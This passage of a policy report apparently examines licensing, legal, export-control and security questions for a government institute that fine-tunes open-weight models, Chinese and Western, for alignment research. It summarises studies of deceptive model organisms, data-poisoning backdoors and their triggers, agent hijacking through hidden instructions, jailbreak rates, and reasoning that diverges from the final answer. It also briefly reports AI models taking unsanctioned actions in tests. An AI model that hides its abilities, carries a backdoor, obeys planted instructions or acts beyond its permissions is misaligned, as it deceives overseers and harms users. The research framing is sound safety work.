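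Lawyers have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program sets their values. If copyright does not protect them, an agreement like Meta's could still be a binding contract for the people who accept it.

### Publishing a model trained to deceive

Suppose a government institute fine-tunes a model to hide its abilities from testers, then posts the weights on Hugging Face with a description of the fine-tuning.

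Apache 2.0 allows a government institute to publish a model it has fine-tuned from Olmo, Pythia, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 or most versions of Qwen. The institute must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. It may release its own changes under stricter terms, such as research use only. Apache 2.0 grants no right to trademarks, so the institute can describe its model as a fine-tuned Olmo but should not present it as Ai2's work. The only doubt comes from documents that accompany the licence. Ai2 asks users to follow its guidelines on responsible use, and OpenAI adds a short policy to gpt-oss that requires users to obey the law. Neither should prevent the release of a clearly labelled research model.

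A recent DeepSeek or GLM model comes with even fewer obligations, since the MIT licence only requires the institute to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence doesn't mention patents, which leaves a small uncertainty for a body that publishes derivatives.

The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* explicitly allows fine-tuning and redistribution. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Moonshot AI exempts internal use from both requirements. Publishing weights is not internal use, but neither requirement applies to an institute that sells nothing.

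Llama is harder because Meta makes its use policy part of the contract. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets the institute modify and redistribute the model and own the changes it makes, and the notices and naming rule are minor obligations. But the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 forbids any attempt to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) works the same way, and ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licence texts, has the same wording for the Llama 4 policy.

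Llama's use policy bans removing safety measures. Training a model to answer dangerous requests would break this rule, but teaching it to hide its abilities would not obviously do so. Many model organisms fall between these cases because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, although the ban covers only intentional acts. The policy also forbids using Llama to deceive people, and its examples include fraud and impersonation. Deceiving testers who have consented is very different from fraud, but the policy has no general exception for safety research.

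Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1 also requires licensees to tell end users about any known dangers of the system. A frank description on the download page would satisfy this requirement. Complying is harder in an auditing game like the one AISI and FAR.AI ran with Llama 3.3, because the game depends on withholding that information from participants. It is unclear whether colleagues in an experiment count as end users, and I expect few lawyers have considered the question.

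Model organisms made from Llama are still common in published research, so a cautious government lawyer is probably a bigger obstacle than a lawsuit from Meta. If Meta found a breach, it could end the licence, and the institute would have to delete its copies. Meta can also change the policy by updating the linked page, and the licence provides no way of notifying users, according to ConductAtlas' commentary on the terms, *Llama Community License Agreement*.

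Google's older Gemma terms raise much the same doubts. The institute would have to bind everyone who downloads its model to Google's prohibited-use policy, which forbids content intended to mislead and attempts to get round safety filters. Google also reserves the right to restrict uses that it reasonably believes break the rules. If the licence were terminated, the institute would have to delete its altered models as well as the original.

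### Terms for government users

None of the five licences has special terms for governments, and some ordinary terms in the Llama licence suit them badly. Users must compensate Meta for third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model, and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. US federal agencies generally can't promise open-ended compensation, because the law bars them from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. British departments often need Treasury approval for liabilities of this kind. The agreement also binds the user's employer, so a researcher who clicks "I Accept" needs the authority to commit her department.

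Llama's use policy bans military use and espionage, which matters if an institute shares its models with a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. Meta announced in November 2024 that US national security agencies could use Llama, and later extended this to allied governments, but it gave both permissions outside the public licence. The policy also bans creating malicious code, so an institute that asks Llama to attack a simulated network, as AISI does with other models, would want written confirmation that this is allowed.

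### Training on another model's outputs

Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) barred users from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. By Llama 3.2, in September, a naming rule had replaced this ban. Under that rule, an institute that has Llama write training documents, fine-tunes Olmo on them and publishes the resulting model must begin the model's name with "Llama", even though the model contains none of Llama's weights.

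Apache 2.0, MIT and the Kimi K3 licence have no such rule, but custom wording can still cause doubt. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether, under the Kimi K2 licence, cleaning a dataset with Kimi and then training a different model on it would count as using Kimi for that model. The relevant clause applies only to large commercial products, so the answer matters little to a public institute, but it could matter to a company that later builds on the institute's data.

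### Are the Chinese licences freer?

Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, argued in 2025 that licensing left many organisations with few good options. Willison quotes his main points in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. Lambert said many companies would not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own computers, because the models came from China. The strongest alternatives were Llama and Gemma, but their licences were restrictive enough that an IT department might well reject them. Lambert saw an opportunity for permissively licensed Western models, including Olmo, and acknowledged his bias.

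A government institute could face the same problem if a Chinese model failed its security review and a Western one failed its legal review. On the licence texts alone, Lambert was right about the models of the time. An institute could publish a deceptive DeepSeek model under the MIT licence without questions about its purpose, but would need a legal opinion to publish a deceptive Llama model.

The contrast has since weakened. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google and Meta have adopted it for newer models. Meanwhile, the terms for the largest Chinese models have become stricter. Kimi K2's licence added only a duty to display the model's name, but K3's also requires large hosting businesses to make an agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Alibaba followed in August 2026 with a custom licence for its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, though it released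 the 27B model under Apache 2.0, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Businesses that sell access to the larger model, or certain work assistants built on it, reportedly need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months.

These clauses can affect a state institute indirectly. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 20 H100 processors, so many university groups could study the institute's altered K3 only by paying a company to run it. Anyone could download this model organism, but few could rent it, because Moonshot's clause also covers derivative works and a large hosting company would need Moonshot's agreement to offer it.

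### Rights in the training data

A licence for a model's weights doesn't settle whether the developer had the right to use the training text. This question is easier to investigate with fully open models, but an institute must also consider its own right to use the text if it copies the training data.

Ai2 publishes Dolma under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-BY), which lets people use and share the collection if they credit its source. The licence covers Ai2's rights in the collection as a database, but it can't grant rights in the individual web pages, which still belong to whoever wrote them. This matters little to an institute that only runs Olmo, but it matters more to one that repeats Olmo's mid-training, because that requires copying billions of words of other people's text.

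The Pile included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, many of them still in copyright. Its main host removed the set in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Researchers can use Pythia's published weights and checkpoints without the books, but they need the books to repeat its training exactly. EleutherAI has since assembled the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, which researchers can use for new experiments but not to reproduce the old ones.

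British law allows copying for computational analysis in non-commercial research if the researcher has lawful access to the work. This helps with ordinary web pages, but probably not with pirated books. Holding weights looks safer than holding data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London ruled that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it did not store them, although a higher court could disagree.

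Open-weight developers avoid most of this scrutiny by not publishing their data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry lists the training data as undisclosed, and Meta describes it only as publicly available online material. Authors who sued Meta obtained internal documents showing that staff had downloaded pirated books to train Llama, which no one could have established from the weights. Meta also trained Llama 4 partly on personal data from public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*. An institute that rejects Pythia because of Books3 and picks a model with undisclosed data has therefore not shown that its choice has fewer copyright or privacy problems.

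### Companies can change course

A permissive licence for one model does not guarantee the same terms for the next, and Meta changed its terms twice in 2026. In April it kept the weights of its new leading model private, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described as a first for the company. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30B model distilled from Muse. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which has neither Llama's naming rule nor its use policy. The model is a natural comparison for Olmo 32B because it is close in size. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports a similar judgement from Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who also notes that the model is not fully open.

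Commercial interest explains Meta's reversal better than a commitment to research does. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes it to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses' wish to control their own models. Meta has promised to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2 for the same reasons.

Alibaba similarly offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then published weights for the Max class with Qwen3.8. But Qwen describes the open version as text-only, with written reasoning that users cannot switch off, while the hosted version accepts images and can answer without reasoning. The open version is therefore less useful for comparing the model's behaviour with and without reasoning.

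### Ai2's funding

Ai2 depends less on sales. Its *NSF OMAI* describes a project, announced in August 2025, to build fully open models for science with a combined $152 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia. An Ai2 researcher leads the project, with partners at four universities. The project has produced Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model from March 2026 that combines two kinds of architecture.

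The Olmo team estimates that training Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, so the award would cover about 55 such runs. In practice it would fund fewer, because the money also has to pay for research, salaries and other models. Ai2 has also lost staff, who are hard to replace with grant money because much of the skill in training a large model lies with the people who have already done it.

Ai2 seems to want to build a larger model. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, redesigned training software for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. GLM-5 and other very large models use this design. The software makes a bigger Olmo more likely, but Ai2 still has to find the computing power and train it. Ai2 also does not make every model fully open. For example, it described AstaBrief, an 8B model for writing scientific reports that it released the same month,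 as open-weight. Alignment teams that want a fully open model well above 32B may depend on MBZUAI completing its K2 Horizon release.

### China's draft export limits

The supply of large Chinese models now depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that comments were due by 15 November, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement.

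According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. The core technology includes weights, important checkpoints and source code. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked.

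The computing threshold would not cover any Chinese model yet, since the largest Chinese training runs use about a fifth of that amount. The parameter threshold already covers Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's current models are below it, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed it, and Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

Most of the models that alignment teams fine-tune are far smaller. A standard estimate of the calculations in training is

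C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For a 27B model to reach 10²⁶, D would have to be

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁴,

or about 620 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The top-ten test is less predictable. It can take account of usage, safety and training efficiency as well as overall performance, and the draft names no official ranking, so a popular small model might qualify.

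China's commerce ministry has tried to reassure users of open models about its proposed export controls. A spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already public through open releases, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Exports involving open-source development would receive automatic licences once the exporter had registered. If the ministry applies the rules that way, developers will keep releasing new weights and may hurry to publish large models before the rules take effect.

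But automatic approval still creates a procedure that officials can later tighten. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. The draft also fits an argument that Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, made two months earlier. Webster argued that officials could already stop releases and had evidently judged that the benefits of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 outweighed the risks, but that a serious cyberattack or a demonstrated biological threat could change that judgement. Webster also notes that Chinese officials can watch for trouble at the American companies first, because the American models are ahead.

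### What a downloaded copy is worth

A common reply to these worries is that nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, which is technically right. A copy on an institute's own computers keeps working whatever the developer or the Chinese government decides, and the draft controls exclude technology that is already public. Apache 2.0 also grants its permissions irrevocably.

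The institute's right to keep using its copy is less secure under the Llama and older Gemma terms, because a breach can oblige it to delete the model. A government can also order its own agencies to remove a model, as the US did with DeepSeek's products in civilian agencies, according to Boston 25 News.

An institute can save only what the developer has published. To let others repeat its work, it would need to save any base version, the licence text and the code that runs the model, and be ready to host the files itself if they disappeared from Hugging Face. All the licences in the table allow this, under the conditions already described.

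Age is the more serious limit. A model that is six months behind the leading closed models today will be 18 months behind in a year if no successor appears. That may not matter much for research on how a backdoor is encoded in the weights, and researchers still use Pythia three years after its release. It matters more for a study like AISI's on blackmail, because if the next generation of closed models games tests in some new way, a saved copy of GLM-5 may not show that behaviour.

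## Security and bias risks in Chinese weights

An institute that keeps its own copy of a Chinese model also keeps whatever the developer trained into it. A security department has to deal with each danger separately, though debates about Chinese AI often lump them together. The table shows how much it helps against each danger to download the weights once and use them only on computers with no internet connection. It also shows what each danger means for an experiment and for a product in everyday use.

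| Risk | Effect of isolated machines | In an alignment experiment | In a deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Removes the risk | None | Serious if the product relies on the developer's API |
| Harmful code in the download | Limits the damage | Could corrupt files or results | Could open the organisation's network to attack |
| Backdoor in the weights | Limits what it can reach | Could add a hidden behaviour to the one under study | Could act on real systems |
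| Biased or insecure output | None | Can distort studies of honesty and spoil generated code | Reaches users and their software |
| Weak safeguards | Keeps outside attackers away | Changes the starting rate of refusals | Exposes users to misuse and manipulation |

### Data and code

Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API sends text to computers that the company controls. Weights on the institute's own machines do not create this risk, because numbers in a file cannot open a network connection. In an August 2026 Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished, Kyle Miller, who co-wrote the CSET study, said that sending data to Beijing "simply cannot happen" when a model runs on the user's own infrastructure.

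That is true of a model that only writes text. Many alignment experiments also give the model tools, such as a browser or a command line, which let it send data anywhere the computer can reach. Isolation matters for these experiments wherever the model comes from. The same article mentions AISI tests in which two American closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

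CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, not through the developers' APIs or copies hosted by other companies. It warns that tests through those services could give different results.

The files in a model release can contain harmful code. Files in Python's older pickle format can run commands on the computer that opens them, and attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to Hugging Face. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and labels, and the main Chinese developers use it, as do Ai2 and Meta. However, some releases include Python files that describe the model's design, and loading the model may run them. The institute can read those files first, or load the model with a widely used program that already supports it. Malicious code on an isolated machine could not send anything out, but it could still alter experimental results.

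### Why weights cannot be read for intent

A backdoor is harder to rule out because it needs no separate program. It consists of small adjustments spread over the same numbers that let the model write English or solve equations, and no line in the file says "if this phrase appears, misbehave". Researchers therefore have to look for backdoors mainly by running the model, and the trigger could be almost any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

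100,000³ = 10¹⁵.

Trying all the candidate triggers at a thousand tests a second would take about 32,000 years, and a tester would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared. Finding a trigger would not show who was responsible. The developer could have planted it, a contractor could have slipped it into the training examples, a stranger could have posted it on the web, or the model could have learned the association by accident.

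The best evidence on how easily a stranger could do this comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

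A poisoned document began with an ordinary passage from the Pile, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In this experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison.

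The team checked the result on a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming training of Pythia 6.9B from its halfway checkpoint. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed, and the model behaved normally without the trigger.

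These backdoors were simple, and Anthropic describes the behaviours as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

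The study also concerns attacks by outsiders. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in training data, so an attacker could target Llama or Olmo as well as Qwen. A developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could use as many documents as it liked and add them at the very end of training, so that no later training would weaken their effect. The figure of 250 documents is therefore little evidence of whether a Chinese company would do this.

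### Detection and the missing case

Methods for finding backdoors have improved less than they should have, given how easy backdoors are to plant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a tool that learns a single list of internal features for two models and identifies those that only one model has. Without a predefined target, the tool found a feature associated with alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3. To measure the feature's effect, the researchers turned it up and down in 17 steps while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

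This comparison is a promising way to find a tendency that shows up in ordinary text about China. But a backdoor with an unknown trigger may never activate on the text being compared, in which case the tool would miss it. Even with full access to the weights, auditors in AISI's auditing game with FAR.AI misclassified most of the models. An institute can look for particular backdoors, but no published method can certify that a large model has none.

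Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that a backdoor in a Chinese model was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented case. He added that current models have difficulty reliably retaining such conditional triggers. The poisoning study only partly supports him, because its backdoors worked reliably immediately after training, though they faded later. The lack of a documented case is only somewhat reassuring, because detection does not work well.

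The same uncertainty applies to every model whose developer keeps the training data private, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. The developers differ in their relationships with governments that might want a backdoor. Intelligence analysts have to assess those relationships, because they cannot be determined from the weights.

For most alignment experiments, a backdoor would matter only if the prompts happened to contain its trigger. A team studying hidden behaviour should still test the starting model before training it, because otherwise it could mistake an existing behaviour for an effect of that training. A product that reads strangers' emails or writes software for a ministry is far more exposed, because an attacker who knew the trigger could send it.

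### Political content

Political bias is much better documented than backdoors. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation in which DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. According to iHLS, the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts V3.1's rate at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. Even in Chinese, most of V3.1's answers did not match the official line.

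CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528 on the same test, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A team that tests a model only in English could miss most of this bias.

Other tests found that switching languages did not avoid the bias. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie, and the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. However, these were chatbots, whose operators may filter answers separately from what the model has learned. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the sovereignty of Taiwan, and all six Chinese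 models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, while MiniMax M2 scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English. The test was narrow, with ten items per language on a single dispute, and it was likely to reveal bias in both languages.

Bias may also depend on which copy of a model is used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models. The copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not show this difference. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, neither copy showed such a difference. The cause could be a change to the weights, a different hidden instruction or different software, so an institute should measure bias on the copy it will use instead of relying on published scores.

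### Code for politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives some reason to think these risks could affect even a study of reward hacking in Python. The American security company ran the full R1 weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and added various descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. Each model received 30,250 prompts, covering 121 configurations with five attempts at each task.

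R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt did not mention a customer. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the customer had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. In a separate trial, R1 built a web application for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to anyone. The flaws were much less serious when the customer was a football fan club.

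The Tibet result is not very strong on its own. Each configuration had 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs where the baseline rate would give about 48. If the baseline also came from 250 independent answers, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The gap is about 2.2 times that, and with 120 modified configurations, chance alone would produce one or two gaps of this size. The better evidence is that the significant increases included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, which chance would be unlikely to single out together. A language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers.

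R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. Alignment teams that monitor a model's reasoning to predict what it will do could therefore be misled.

FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from a Washington policy institute, suggests that the flaws may be deliberate. It argues that the flaws appeared only after the model had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike reported that pattern for refusals, not for flawed code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure programs. It favors emergent misalignment as the explanation. On this account, training the model to follow the party line may have caused it to form negative associations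 with certain names, which then affected its work in general.

CrowdStrike's explanation has some indirect support. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, appeared aligned in standard tests but became more misaligned under a coding prompt as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. Context-dependent misbehaviour can therefore arise without anyone designing the trigger, in an American model as well as a Chinese one. But in that experiment, training on bad code led to bad behaviour elsewhere, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to make code worse, and nobody has shown this directly.

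### Refusals by coding models in 2026

In May 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, for its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026). To test refusals, it requested software that a US agency might want for work on China, such as a tool for detecting Chinese hackers, and made similar requests about Russia as a control. A model that refused only the request about China was probably reacting to China and not to military or police work in general.

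Average refusal rates on the China-related tasks were 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The rates vary so much among the Chinese models that knowing a model is Chinese does little to predict its refusal rate. They also contradict Booz Allen's claim, in its technical appendix, that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". The Russia prompts are a useful but incomplete control, because the list has 11 prompts about China and only 9 about Russia, with no Russian counterpart for an app for Chinese whistleblowers or one for the Uyghur diaspora.

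Booz Allen also compared code written for a US federal agency with code written for no stated customer. Qwen's vulnerability score was 130% higher for the agency. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's scores also rose, one by 5% and the other by 20%, while Kimi's did not change and Claude's fell by 18%. This comparison doesn't show whether the models responded to the customer being American or to it being a government agency. Booz Allen's test customers also included a Chinese government agency, which would be the right control for the headline figure. Because Claude was the only American model tested, it is also hard to tell whether its result reflects its country of origin or something specific to Claude.

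Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs counted in the appendix received a vulnerability score. If models refuse different tasks, the remaining programs cannot be compared fairly. Booz Allen says it found no backdoors and has no proof of intent, and it calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services.

An alignment team that uses a Chinese model to write its test environments or training code should review that code, as it would with any model. Prompts pose a more specific risk. If a scenario tells the model it works for a British or American agency, part of any difference in its behaviour could be a reaction to the employer. Running the same scenario with a neutral employer is an easy control.

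### Weak safeguards

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

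Nine months later, GLM-5.2 did considerably better. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, though new attacks that CAISI developed with an automated system succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. CAISI tested those models with their developers' external filters on, so the comparison is fair for someone choosing a product but does not show that GLM's weights are less safe than, say, Llama's.

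Weak safeguards do little harm in a closed laboratory, where outsiders cannot send the model malicious emails and researchers often remove refusals on purpose. They matter more when they serve as the baseline for an experiment. If a jailbroken model already answers 94% of harmful requests, fine-tuning can raise that rate by at most six percentage points. A team studying whether fine-tuning weakens the model's resistance would need a different test or a starting model that refuses more.

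### Censorship as a test of honesty methods

Trained-in censorship interferes with some experiments, but researchers also study it directly. Cooney and colleagues found that many model organisms built to lie may not believe what they are meant to hide. A censored model could avoid this problem, because its developer had a real reason to suppress what it knows. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models in this way in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*.

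The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set aside ten of those for tuning their methods. For the other 90, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and checked them with a second model. Qwen often gave false answers to these questions but sometimes gave true ones, which shows that it had the knowledge.

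Three approaches drew the facts out best. In one, the researchers dropped the chat format and wrote the start of a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give another, then let the model continue. In the second, they put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty. With ten attempts per question, an 8B Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73% after. The training examples did not mention the sensitive subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model's weights.

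The first two approaches also worked on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and the 397B version of Qwen3.5, although no method removed false answers completely. Getting the model to write the user's next message, which had worked on artificial model organisms, made the Qwen models less honest. Methods that work on model organisms may therefore fail on concealment that a company trained into a model for its own purposes.

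Detecting the falsehoods was easier than preventing them. Qwen judged the accuracy of its own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did when those answers were presented as another model's. Asking Qwen to confess worked less well, and the 8B model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

Censorship is only one form of dishonesty. The models have learned to avoid particular subjects, which is simpler than working out when a lie would serve a goal. Casademunt and colleagues also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. They note that removing refusals would probably have beaten the other methods on questions the models always refuse.

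In their experiments, fine-tuning Qwen on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made it more truthful on the censored subjects, perhaps by weakening the censorship. A team studying honesty in Qwen for another purpose could see the same improvement after training it with a new method, and wrongly credit the method. The team should compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning, and report scores with and without questions about China.

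A model with American weights that is distilled from a Chinese model can apparently inherit some of its biases without inheriting others. Casademunt and colleagues excluded a 70B Llama model trained on R1's answers because it stated far fewer falsehoods than R1. CrowdStrike found that the same distilled model often reacted to political triggers in coding tasks even more strongly than R1 did.

### What published training data would change

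A backdoor is hard to find even when the training data is open. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 15 million. A filter might catch pages of random characters, but a subtler attack could look like ordinary writing. Souly and colleagues cite research in which attackers taught a model a response to a particular prompt that never appeared in the training text, so even a complete search could miss the attack. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters training sets, which publishing the data afterwards does not prevent.

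Defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to act first. Once the data is public, anyone can search it with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the documents. If someone discovers a trigger, researchers can trace it to its source and retrain the model without that data. This assumes that the developer published the data it used. If intermediate checkpoints are available, an outsider can test that assumption by repeating a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and checking that the result roughly matches the next, which takes a small fraction of the compute of a full run.

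Published data is more useful against bias, because researchers know which words to look for. They could test CrowdStrike's explanation on Olmo by adding examples of political refusals to its post-training data, without changing anything else, and measuring whether its code for customers in Tibet gets worse. They could also check whether Olmo picked up any political bias from the Qwen answers in its training data. When Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on DeepSeek's answers to ordinary questions, it became less honest about censored subjects, whereas the original Alpaca answers to the same questions made it more honest.

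## Whether a government institute may and should build on Chinese models

The law can bar an institute from running a Chinese model on its computers even if the model passes the institute's security review. The strictest rules so far are American, and most of them apply to named companies rather than to all Chinese AI. DeepSeek faces the most restrictions.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government keep technology out of federal systems if the supplier poses a security risk. The restrictions took effect in July, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made them public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order appeared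 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day.

The order binds federal civilian agencies and has two main clauses, which lawyers at Wiley quote in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). One requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products" from procurement. The other requires them to remove those products from their computer systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, but Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the purchasing ban covers third-party services too. Under the wording Wiley quotes, an agency could apparently buy another company's DeepSeek-based product and then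 have to remove it. Many contractors must also check whether they or their subcontractors have used such products in federal work, and report any they find within three business days.

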